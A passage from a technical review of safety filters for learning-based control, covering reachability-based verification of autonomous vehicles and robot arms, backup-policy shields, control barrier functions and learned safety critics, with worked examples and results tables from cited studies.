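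A vehicle can approach a crossing with the same position and speed whether or not a pedestrian is near, so a set defined only over these two variables cannot distinguish the two cases. A designer who computes the set offline can treat the crossing as permanently blocked, but the vehicle would then stop there even when nobody is near. Including pedestrians in the state instead adds four variables per person, two for position and two for velocity, and the number of people keeps changing. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) describes control invariant sets as hard to obtain in traffic because nobody knows how the others will move. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) adds that engineers would have to verify an impractical number of situations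 beforehand, even after grouping similar ones.

A filter that predicts online computes a region containing everywhere each road user could be at each time, then checks whether it overlaps with where the vehicle could be at that time. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated this on a real automated car at Carnegie Mellon University in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014).

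These enclosures grow quickly. A pedestrian who can walk in any direction at 2 m/s could be anywhere in an area of 13 m² after one second and 314 m² after five. In dense traffic, the predicted areas soon cover the whole road, and the filter would reject almost every plan that looks several seconds ahead. Assuming that others obey traffic rules makes these areas smaller, because the prediction can leave out wrong-way driving and excessive speed.

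The number of road users also affects the computing time. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with a rough model that gives a quick, cautious answer, then refine the model while time remains. If time runs out early, the filter may reject a safe plan but will not accept an unsafe one.

Kochdumper and colleagues tested prediction with moving obstacles in the 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Their agent collided 10 times without the filter and never with it. It reached its goal in 1,907 scenarios without the filter and 1,925 with it. However, the filter checked only the next 0.8 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs almost 4 seconds to stop. To extend the guarantee beyond that horizon, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a failsafe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe stop.

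### A terminal set that changes with time

Moving obstacles also complicate the terminal set T. A vehicle that stops in a junction is safe only until crossing traffic arrives. The terminal set must therefore depend on time, and the proof needs a controller that takes the system from T(t) into T(t + 1) at every step, however the obstacles and people move. Finding such sets is arguably the same problem that made offline computation so hard.

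Pek and Althoff avoid most of this difficulty by using manoeuvres that can be shown to be safe with a formula. They define the invariably safe set as all states from which the vehicle can avoid collisions forever, given everything other road users may do. They compute only the part of this set in which the vehicle can brake or swerve in time.

For braking behind another car, let v and b be the vehicle's speed and maximum deceleration, v_f and b_f those of the car in front, and δ the reaction time. If the front car can brake at least as hard, the vehicle is safe at a distance of

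v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f) + vδ.

With b = 4 m/s², b_f = 5 m/s² and δ = 0.3 s, a car travelling at 13.9 m/s needs a gap of 9 m behind another car at the same speed, and 28.3 m to a stationary obstacle. The gap behind the moving car can be shorter because the safe set moves with that car.

At higher speeds, a vehicle can avoid an obstacle by swerving later than it would have to brake. With a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² and the same reaction time, changing to a lane 3.5 m away takes 1.24 seconds. At 13.9 m/s, the vehicle covers 17.2 m in that time, which is 11 m less than it needs to stop. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving. Swerving only helps if the other lane is free, which must be checked against the prediction.

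The planner takes a trajectory from any source and finds the last moment when the vehicle would still be in the computed safe set. From that moment, it plans an emergency manoeuvre that ends in the safe set, usually by stopping in a permitted place. If it can't find one, the vehicle continues with the previous verified plan, which is still valid because the earlier prediction covered everything other road users were allowed to do. Only the short first part of the intended trajectory has to be safe against all these possibilities, so the rapid growth of the predicted areas matters less.

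### Test drives and legal safety

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one test, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and steered from side to side while the car approached a foam dummy. The filter stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. Checking a plan took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three experiments they describe in detail, on a processor they had slowed to 1.2 GHz to save energy.

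They also measured how often the filter would intervene in ordinary traffic. A person drove a 17 km route near Munich four times, and they ran the check on the recordings afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the filter made 6,157 checks and failed to verify 101 of them, or 1.64%. They examined each case by hand:

| Reason | Cases | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car in front | 26 | yes |
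| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Solver failed to find an existing manoeuvre | 14 | no |
| Another car left the mapped area | 7 | no |

More than half of the interventions were unnecessary, but most of these came from fixable gaps in the software. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Since a person was driving, the recordings don't show how a learning agent's proposals would fare or how other drivers would react to the interventions.

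Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the guarantee legal safety, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. In critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, their vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner ignored other road users. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, also reports user studies of an adaptive cruise control system in which passengers felt safer and more comfortable with the filter.

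Legal safety makes useful driving possible, because a filter that had to allow for oncoming cars swerving across the centre line could hardly ever certify driving on a two-way road. But the proof does not cover every crash. When the vehicle brakes in its own lane, the planner of Pek and Althoff ignores the traffic behind, because the law requires those drivers to keep their distance. Hard braking can then cause a rear-end collision that injures people even though the guarantee holds. A driver who runs a red light can also cause a crash that the filter's prediction had ruled out. The prediction adapts once such misbehaviour is detected, but by then the vehicle may have no safe manoeuvre left.

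Pek and Althoff argue that if a collision happens anyway, one can prove that someone else broke the rules. This only follows if the rest of the model is correct. Their method assumes that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into view, and their emergency planner uses a simplified vehicle model without disturbances. They propose enlarging the obstacles to cover tracking errors but don't develop this part of the proof.

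### A robot arm beside a person

Predictions of how people move near a robot arm must be based on physical limits, because people there follow no traffic rules. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an industrial safety standard. It encloses each part of the person and each link of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap only if their centre lines are closer together than the sum of their radii, so checking for overlap is very fast.

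The agent chooses new target positions for the six joints every 0.2 seconds, while the filter checks the motion every 4 milliseconds. The filter lets the arm take the next short step only if the arm could then brake to a stop before the person could reach it. A check takes 0.5 milliseconds on average. Because the checks are frequent, the arm can react quickly even though the agent plans slowly.

Hard braking keeps the predicted areas small, so the arm can work much closer to a person. At the normal limits on acceleration and jerk, a joint moving at its top speed of 2 rad/s would need about 1.1 seconds to stop, and a hand could move 2.3 m in that time. The filter instead brakes at the motors' physical limits, which takes about 0.23 seconds, so the hand could move only 0.45 m.

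Thumm and Althoff tested the filter in simulation, using the recorded motion of a person who walked to a table and worked there. With random goals, the unfiltered agent hit the person in about 20% of episodes. The filtered agent caused no collisions while the arm was moving, and both agents eventually reached about 65% of their goals. In about 10% of episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm. The remaining quarter of episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

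In a second test, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unfiltered agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes during the second half. It never learned to reach the goal reliably. The filtered agent learned to move around the person, because collisions no longer ended episodes before the agent could find a way past.

The guarantee here is passive safety, which requires only that the machine be stationary during any collision. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken their safety rules to legal or passive safety, so that unavoidable harm caused by others does not count as a violation. A stationary arm is usually much less dangerous than a moving one, but a person can still be injured by walking into it, especially if it holds a sharp tool. Passive safety protects less on a road, because a car stopped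 in a traffic lane can still be hit at full speed.

The proof for the robot arm also depends on measuring every joint of the person within known error bounds, and on a controller that follows the planned motion exactly. Someone who trips and throws out an arm can move a hand faster than the assumed 2 m/s and reach the robot before it stops. Raising the assumed speed to 4 m/s would cover more of these movements, but would also double the distance the filter must allow for a hand to travel while the robot brakes.

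## Letting a backup policy define the safe set, and how the approaches compare

A filter needs neither a precomputed set nor an online search if its backup sequence always comes from one fixed policy, such as full braking. A state then counts as safe if, in simulation, this policy keeps the system in X and brings it into T within a fixed time. Simulating one policy is much quicker than searching for a plan.

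### A control invariant set that nobody computes

Let π be the backup policy. Inside T it acts as the terminal controller, which keeps the system in T. With disturbances left out, the simulation from a state s gives s₀ = s and sᵢ₊₁ = g(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)). For a horizon of N steps, let

I_N = {s : s₀, …, s_N lie in X and s_N lies in T}.

This set is control invariant for the same reason that a certified plan can be shifted by one step. If s passes the test, so does s₁, because the simulation from s₁ consists of s₁, …, s_N and one new state, s_{N+1}, which the terminal controller keeps in T. The system therefore never leaves I_N under π.

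The set I_N can therefore replace I in the one-step check, with φ(s, a) = 1 if g(s, a) lies in I_N. The filter needs no description of the set, because it can check whether a state belongs to it with one simulation. With N = 0 the set is T, and a longer horizon can only add states.

The set I_N covers more or less of the safe region depending on the choice of π. For the vehicle in front of the wall, let T again be standstill. If π brakes at the full 4 m/s², I_N contains every safe state with a speed of up to 2N m/s. If π brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s², stopping from 8 m/s takes 16 m instead of 8 m. A vehicle 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s then fails the test, although it could stop in time by braking fully.

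*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) compared safe sets defined by backup policies with Hamilton-Jacobi results and found that a good backup policy gives a set close to the maximal one in many practical problems.

### Switching to the backup or staying near the agent's action

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, uses the test to switch between two policies. The shield simulates the agent's action for one step, followed by the backup policy. If the backup policy recovers, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts for this step. This is action replacement, and the backup action is safe because the current state passed the same test one step earlier. The recovery policy can be any policy, including one trained with reinforcement learning. Bastani assumes known, deterministic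 dynamics, and *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to stochastic dynamics.

Backup control barrier functions use the same simulation for action projection. They measure how far each simulated state is from the edge of X and how far inside T the last one lies. The smallest of these margins is at least zero exactly when the current state is in I_N, so it can serve as a barrier function. The filter also calculates how a small change in the current state would shift each simulated state. This tells it how fast each margin would change under a given action, and it requires

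rate of change of the margin ≥ −κ · margin

for every simulated state. If actions enter the dynamics linearly, these conditions are linear in a, and a quadratic program finds the nearest action that satisfies them. The backup policy's own action always does, so in theory a solution exists.

Suppose the vehicle's backup policy is full braking. The smallest distance to the wall along the simulation is d − v²/8, and it changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/4). At 10 m and 8 m/s, this smallest distance is 2 m. With κ = 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ −3 m/s².

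### Safe behaviour that the backup test rejects

Both filters judge the agent by what the backup policy could do next, even if the agent's own plan is safe. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car in a clear lane whose backup manoeuvre is to move two lanes over, into an empty lane. Another car is driving in the lane between. Just before the manoeuvre becomes impossible, the shield makes the car change lanes, although it could have continued in its own lane.

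A filter called gatekeeper reduces this problem by trying many switching times. It simulates the agent's policy for up to several seconds, then the backup policy, and looks for the latest switch that still ends safely. Model predictive shielding is the special case that tries only a switch after one step, so gatekeeper accepts every state that the shield accepts.

Kim and colleagues compared the filters in two simulations with five trials each. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. The backup policy returned the robot to a side pocket. In the second, a car drove along the highway described above.

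| Filter | Hallway: steps with the agent's action unchanged | Reached the goal | Time per decision | Highway: steps unchanged | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |

In the hallway, the agent using the shield or the barrier function retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the agent let one obstacle pass, and gatekeeper then certified the whole trip because the goal was also a safe place to stay. Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's decision time to 1.3 ms.

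The percentages count any change to the action, however small, which puts a projecting filter at a disadvantage. The gatekeeper result also depends on a long prediction. The simulated trip could last 22 seconds, 10 under the agent's policy and 12 under the backup policy, and the filter needs the obstacle's position throughout. For pedestrians and other cars, the sets enclosing their possible positions grow over time, so few plans of that length would pass the safety check.

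### Learning the backup policy

Designers usually write the backup policy by hand, often as a linear controller around a steady state, and such policies tend to recover from only a small part of the safe region. In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) enlarge T and adjust its controller using sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves polynomial inequalities. The result is certified, but sum-of-squares methods scale poorly with the number of state variables.

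Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup policy instead. Their method, PS2-RL, begins with a policy whose only task is to arrive safely in T. A run that first reaches T after k steps without leaving X earns γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1, and every other run earns 0. With s′ = g(s, a), the value of an action satisfies

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is in T,
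Q(s, a) = 0 if s is outside X,
Q(s, a) = γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) otherwise.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can learn this function. Maximising it favours arrival over failure and early arrival over late. With γ = 0.92, arriving after 10 steps has a value of 0.43, and arriving after 20 steps has a value of 0.19. Speed matters because a state fails a 20-step test if the policy needs 21 steps to arrive from it.

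The learned policy needs no certificate. If the network steers badly from some state, the simulation leaves X or misses T, and the filter treats that state as unsafe. Poor training makes I_N smaller, but the states that remain in it are still safe. Only T and its terminal controller need a proof. Yun and colleagues use a small ellipsoid around a steady state for T and a linear terminal controller.

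They then freeze the backup policy and train a second policy for the task. The last layer of its network is the quadratic program of the backup barrier function, which replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. Gradients can pass through this layer, so the policy learns with the corrections in place. Yun and colleagues prove that if the underlying network can approximate the permitted policies, the network with the layer can too. However, a better safe policy may exist that this backup policy cannot certify.

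The safety guarantee holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, but it requires a known, deterministic model with no disturbance w, in which actions enter linearly. The system must also start in I_N, and the controller must act often enough that conditions checked at separate moments also hold between them.

### Results on a lane and a loop

Yun and colleagues compared PS2-RL with seven baselines on two simulated tasks. They trained each method with 10 random seeds and tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes.

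In the lane task, a simple vehicle model with three state variables had to follow a wave that swung 2.5 m to each side, but the lane allowed only 1.8 m, so no safe policy could follow the whole wave. Even a vehicle that followed it exactly inside the lane and stayed at the edge whenever the wave went outside would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 m. A vehicle that ignored the wave and drove down the middle would have an error of 1.77 m.

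In the other task, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop of 1.5 m radius and flip over at the top. The loop reached a height of 3.5 m, but the ceiling was at 3 m. The errors in the table are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Lane: sideways error | Lane: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL with learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
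| PS2-RL with analytic backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Explicit barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Limit on expected cost (Lagrangian) | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Limit on expected cost (constrained policy optimisation) | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

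The comparison with the analytic backup is the most informative, because only the policy that steers the system into T differs. Learning that policy cut the sideways error by 45% and the quadrotor's position error by 56%. It also enlarged the safe set. In the lane task, the share of tested states from which the backup policy recovers within one second rose from 23% to 33%. Among states relevant to the quadrotor's loop, the share rose from 60% to 84%, and just below the ceiling it rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. The learned backup had a larger error in the vehicle's speed (0.80 m/s against 0.43 m/s), but the reward weighted sideways position much more heavily.

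The other comparisons are less even. In the lane task, the explicit barrier function did about as well as driving straight down the middle, which Yun and colleagues attribute to the small set that sum-of-squares optimisation produced. They could not synthesise a barrier function this way for the quadrotor, so they used a standard construction that controls only the thrust. This construction cannot tilt the drone away from the ceiling, whereas simulating a backup manoeuvre shows the effect of every control. The shield's task policy was trained without the shield, so part of the gap between the shield and PS2-RL comes from training rather than the safety test.

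The large penalty produced no violations in 10,000 lane episodes and tracked better than the explicit barrier function, but it offers no proof of safety. On the quadrotor, the same approach exceeded the ceiling in a few episodes, by at most 4 mm.

Yun and colleagues trained another backup policy for the lane task, with a three-second horizon, to see how close the learned set can come to the maximal one. At 5 m/s, its set covered 98.18% of the states that a Hamilton-Jacobi grid classed as safe. This figure applies to one cross-section of a system with three state variables. The tracking results come from the one-second horizon, and no grid can provide a reference for the quadrotor.

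They also tested the projection layer separately, using the best quadrotor policy. With the layer, every episode was safe. When they removed it after training, the drone broke through the ceiling in every episode, by 0.49 m on average, because the network had learned to rely on the correction instead of avoiding the ceiling itself. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it also kept every episode safe, but training through the layer gave errors 41 to 45% lower.

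Training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the lane task and 40 minutes for the quadrotor task on one graphics processor, while training the task policy took 4.4 and 12.8 hours, respectively. Each decision took 0.34 ms in the lane task and 0.62 ms in the quadrotor task, far less than the 50 and 20 ms between decisions. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but each decision took only 0.82 ms, and all episodes remained safe. Neither version of the quadrotor task had a floor, so the quadrotor could drop below ground level during a recovery without breaking a rule.

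### Why a method with a proof left the lane

With model predictive shielding, the vehicle left the lane in 2.2% of episodes, by up to 0.67 m. The induction proof rules this out if the shield simulates exactly what will happen and always executes the backup it has simulated, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

Yun and colleagues suspect chattering, in which the shield switches back and forth between the task policy and the recovery policy near the edge of the lane, and the vehicle makes abrupt corrections. This is dangerous if the real motion between two decisions differs even slightly from the simulated motion, because the vehicle has almost no margin left.

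Their experiment allows another explanation. They chose starting states from which PS2-RL's backup policy recovers and used the same selection for the baselines. The shield has its own recovery policy, which may fail from some of those states. When it fails, the shield's implementation falls back on a linear controller that has no guarantee.

Barrier functions have a related weakness, because their conditions describe a controller that reacts continuously. For the same vehicle at 10 m and 8 m/s, setting κ to 4 per second makes the condition a ≤ 0, so the filter allows coasting. If the filter decides 20 times per second, coasting for one step reduces the margin from 2 m to 1.6 m, and the next decision requires some braking. If it decides only twice per second, the vehicle coasts to 6 m before the next decision but still needs 8 m to stop, so it will crash even though the filter followed its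 condition exactly. PS2-RL used the same value of κ for its safety constraints, but it made 20 or 50 decisions per second and recorded no violations.

### Thousands of conditions in one inequality

A robot that detects obstacles with a laser scanner needs many more conditions. The robot dog in *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) measures distances in 120 directions, and its filter checks each direction at 20 moments over the next four seconds. That gives 2,400 conditions, besides those on the current state and the terminal set, and the limits on the commands.

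Cinun and Hu merge them with a smooth minimum. For M margins m₁, …, m_M it is

−(1/k) · log(e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·m_M)),

where a larger k gives a closer approximation. The result is never greater than the smallest margin, so if it is at least zero, every condition holds. It can be too low by up to log(M)/k, so the filter gives up some room in exchange for speed. One barrier inequality then remains, and a formula gives the nearest action without a solver. A decision took 2.5 ms, compared with 30.5 ms when a solver handled the conditions separately.

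In simulation, the robot failed if it hit an obstacle, fell or touched the outer wall. With the filter, it failed in 0.3% of episodes on its training maps, and in 1.2%, 11.4% and 38.6% on three maps increasingly different from them. On two real courses, it reached its goal in 73% and 77% of 30 trials each, compared with 63% and 17% for the best other method.

These failures do not contradict the theorem, which covers a simplified robot that moves on a plane and follows its speed commands exactly. The backup policy lets the commanded speed decay at a rate of 8 per second, so the simplified robot stops from 2 m/s within 0.25 m, but a real robot dog may need more room. The theorem also assumes that the filter acts continuously, while the actual filter acts ten times per second. Along the backup trajectory, the theorem guarantees safety only at the 20 moments tested.

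### Replacing the terminal set with a long horizon

In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) drop the terminal set and simulate an arbitrary policy over a long horizon. They call the result a policy control barrier function. It is valid if the simulated system always comes closest to danger before the horizon ends, as it does when the policy brings the system to rest in time.

If the horizon is too short, the filter accepts unsafe states, which can happen with any short prediction that lacks a terminal set. In a simulated Segway, a horizon of 5 seconds led to unsafe behaviour, 10 seconds was enough to prevent it, and extending the horizon to 30 seconds made no visible difference.

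Knoedler and colleagues account for disturbances by simulating many random ones and using the worst result. This covers the sampled disturbances but not every admissible one. On a small real quadcopter, they used 64 samples and a horizon of 5 seconds, and the filter ran 100 times per second on a laptop. It avoided an obstacle on all six test trajectories. A version that did not simulate disturbances always collided with the same settings.

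### What each approach costs and rejects

The times in this table come from different machines and tasks, so only large differences mean anything.

| Approach | Work before operation | Work at each decision | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed control invariant set | Computing the set: about two minutes for a zonotope with 20 state variables, out of reach for fine grids beyond about four or five | Containment test or small optimisation: 0.03 ms for a motor, 3.4 ms for five pendulums | Safe states outside the computed set |
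| Optimised plan ending in T | Finding a small T | Search for a plan: 6 to 39 ms for a robot arm, seconds for a robust version | States with no plan within the horizon, and plans the solver misses |
| Backup policy with switching | Finding T and a backup policy | Simulation: 1 to 3 ms | States from which this one policy does not recover |
| Backup policy with barrier constraints | The same, plus 14 to 40 minutes if the policy is learned | Simulation and projection: 0.3 to 31 ms | The same, plus actions that use up the margin too quickly |

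In theory, the backup policy accepts the smallest set of states, the optimised plan a larger one, and the maximal control invariant set the largest. If the backup policy recovers from a state, its actions form a plan that an optimiser with the same horizon and terminal set could have found. Every state with such a plan also lies in the maximal control invariant set. In practice the order can change, because a computed zonotope may be much smaller than the maximal set and a solver may miss an existing plan. For the quadrotor, nobody can compute the maximal set on a grid, so the only alternatives to a learned backup policy are much cruder sets.

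A precomputed set is the better choice for the electric motor from the earlier section, which has two state variables and fixed limits. A backup policy is more useful for a machine with ten state variables, or when X changes during operation, since the next simulation can use the new constraints. The terminal set must also remain safe under those constraints, which is hard to ensure in traffic.

PS2-RL is fast partly because it leaves out disturbances. Robust control invariant sets and plans based on enclosures allow for every admissible disturbance w, but a single simulated trajectory does not. To get the same guarantee, the filter would have to enclose all the states that the backup policy could reach and check that the whole enclosure fits in X and T, which would take longer and reject more actions.

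## The case for learned safety values without a full proof

The proof for the learned backup policy in the previous section still holds because the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre exactly. Some robots have no model accurate enough for that. A humanoid's motion depends on how each foot strikes the floor, a robot hand rolls objects between fingertips that stick and slip, and nobody has usable equations for sweets sliding out of an open bag.

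The case for learned safety values starts with robots on which neither check can run, because the realistic alternative to an imperfect filter is then no filter. A learned filter needs only recorded or simulated experience, and the simulation can cover the robot's whole body instead of a simplified model. A proof about a simplified model may also fail to hold for the real robot, as the robot dog's failures on real courses showed.

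### Learning the safety value from experience

The Hamilton-Jacobi value V(s) measures the system's closest approach to danger under the best control. When the state has dozens of variables, a grid of these values is too large to store, so researchers train a neural network to approximate V(s). *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) does this for a car-racing simulator whose dynamics it treats as unknown.

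They use a value that depends on the action as well. Let ℓ(s) again be the distance to the unsafe region, counted as negative inside it. Q(s, a) is the closest approach to danger if the system takes action a now and the best possible actions afterwards. With disturbances left out and s′ as the next state, it satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = min{ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions. For the vehicle 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s, Q is 2 for full braking, 0.125 for braking at 2 m/s² and −2 for coasting, so coasting is unsafe. The filter can read this from Q without predicting s′, so it needs no model during operation.

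The network that approximates Q is called a safety critic. Training adjusts the critic until the two sides of the equation roughly agree on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. If actions are continuous, the algorithm cannot try every a′, so a second network learns to output the action with the highest Q. This network is the fallback policy, and it can also take over in an emergency.

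In practice, most methods change the equation slightly. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, add a discount factor γ just below 1, which ensures that the equation has a single solution and that repeated updates approach it:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

The discount gives the present distance extra weight, which makes states look safer than they are. For example, a vehicle 7.5 m from the line at 8 m/s is 0.5 m short of its braking distance, so its true V is −0.5, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value is about +0.9. With γ = 0.99 the value is −0.35, which is correctly negative, but a vehicle up to 0.15 m short of its braking distance would still count as safe. Even a perfectly trained critic can therefore accept unsafe states, unless the filter requires a large enough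 margin.

The simplest filter lets the agent act while V(s) is above a threshold and then switches to the fallback policy. Oh and colleagues object that the switch feels like a sudden loss of control to a human driver. Their filter instead executes the action closest to the driver's that satisfies Q(s, a) ≥ βV(s), with β between 0 and 1. This is the earlier barrier condition with κ = 1 − β, so the filter starts braking sooner and more gently. In a study with 83 drivers, the filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with unassisted driving, and drivers felt more in control than with the switching filter.

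### The step that a wrong critic breaks

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, identify two conditions under which a critic gives a valid filter. With positive values meaning safe, they are:

1. If Q(s, a) ≥ 0, then s breaks no constraint.
2. If Q(s, a) ≥ 0, then some action a′ in the next state has Q(s′, a′) ≥ 0.

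The exact Q satisfies both conditions, because the minimum in the safety Bellman equation is nonnegative only if both of its terms are. A critic does not have to be exact, because any function that meets the two conditions defines a control invariant set, and the usual induction applies.

A learned critic satisfies the equation only approximately, and mainly near its training data. If the filter can measure ℓ(s), it can check the first condition directly. The second condition is the induction step, which a wrong critic breaks. Suppose the critic's values are 0.5 m too high for the vehicle at 10 m and 8 m/s. Braking at 1.5 m/s² has a true value of −0.38 m, but the critic's estimate is +0.12 m, so the filter accepts the action. From the next state, even full braking takes the vehicle 0.38 m over the line, so no action is safe.

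Such overestimates can be fatal even if the critic makes them in only a few states, because the system may visit those states often. An agent that earns more reward close to the limit will spend much of its time there, where small errors matter most.

### What learned filters have achieved

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned filter to keep a humanoid away from people. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses one to try to stop a robot hand from dropping things. Nakamura and colleagues worked with camera images. The table shows how often each robot broke its safety rule. For the humanoid, the policy without the filter was trained separately.

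| Task | Trials per setting | Violations without filter | Violations with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking near a protected area (simulated) | 4,096 | 19.6% | 0.05% |
| Humanoid pushed near a protected area (simulated) | 4,096 | 78.5% | 14.6% |
| Real hand, motion capture | 1,200 goals | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Real hand, wrist camera | 1,200 goals | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Arm lifting a block from between two others (simulated) | 50 | 36% | 20% |
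| Real arm lifting an open bag of sweets | 15 | 73% | 27% |

The humanoid robot has 29 joints, and no part of its body may enter the protected area. Searching for the nearest safe action at every step would be slow with so many joints, so Zhang and colleagues train a third network to output the corrected action directly. Its training loss is the squared change to the action plus λ times the amount by which the critic's value falls short of the required margin. When no action meets the margin, the same loss favours the action with the least predicted harm. After a strong push, where a hard projection has no solution, the humanoid gives up its balance and falls away from the protected area.

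With the learned filter, the walking robot kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. A much simpler filter treats the robot as a point that follows velocity commands instantly and adds a 40 cm margin for the body. Each filter allowed two violations in 4,096 walks, but the simple one earned about 8% less reward. With a looser setting, the simple filter matched the learned filter's reward but allowed 12 violations. After pushes, the learned filter kept the robot safe in 85.5% of episodes and the best simple filter in 84.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

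Those who demand proof can also point out that every walk began at rest outside the protected area, where standing still would have been safe, so both violations were avoidable. The result also depends on tuning. On a test system with only two state variables, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues state that their critic is not a formal certificate, and their tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations without statistics.

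**The hand.** Chuang and colleagues' hand has 16 joints and moves a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife or a wineglass into a requested position, with the wrist at any angle. Their filter adds a learned correction δ to the 16 joint commands. During its training, each step before a drop earns

1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16),

where w sets the price of a correction (here it is not a disturbance). The reward is always positive, so the filter can never gain by dropping the object early. Operators can change w after training to trade safety against performance.

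With motion capture, the filter cut the number of drops from 16 to 4, or from one every 12.5 minutes to one every 50. The share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, 46 drops remained, 40 of them with the wineglass. This may be partly because the camera-based estimates of the wineglass's position sometimes had large errors that did not occur in simulation.

This filter has no safety critic when it runs. In simulations with the rubber duck, Chuang and colleagues compared it with two filters that do:

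| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Critic with barrier condition, at a similar drop rate | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Critic with switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

The hand results are therefore good evidence for learned filters, but weaker evidence for learned Hamilton-Jacobi values. They also don't show whether the remaining drops were avoidable, because nobody knows the hand's true safe set.

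Nakamura and colleagues train a world model, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. People label images that show a failure, such as spilled sweets, and a classifier trained on these labels replaces ℓ(s). The critic then learns from the world model's predictions, so its training causes no further spills.

In one recorded failure of the block-lifting task, the critic's value turned negative at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks had just begun to tip and could no longer be stopped from falling. The classifier did not detect the problem until step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. In the test with the bag of sweets, the filter also did not interfere with a competent policy, which spilled a single sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter.

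A simulated car with three state variables allowed a comparison with the exact solution. The critic, working from images, wrongly classed 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The fallback policy crashed from 10 of 250 starting states from which an exact controller could guarantee safety. A 4% failure rate on such an easy system is a strong argument for requiring a full proof, since nobody can measure the corresponding rate for the bag-of-sweets task.

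Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would give assurance only with respect to the training data. When they left right turns out of the data, the critic classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash. That error was cautious, but leaving out a type of failure could lead the critic to class unsafe states as safe, because the classifier would have no examples of that failure.

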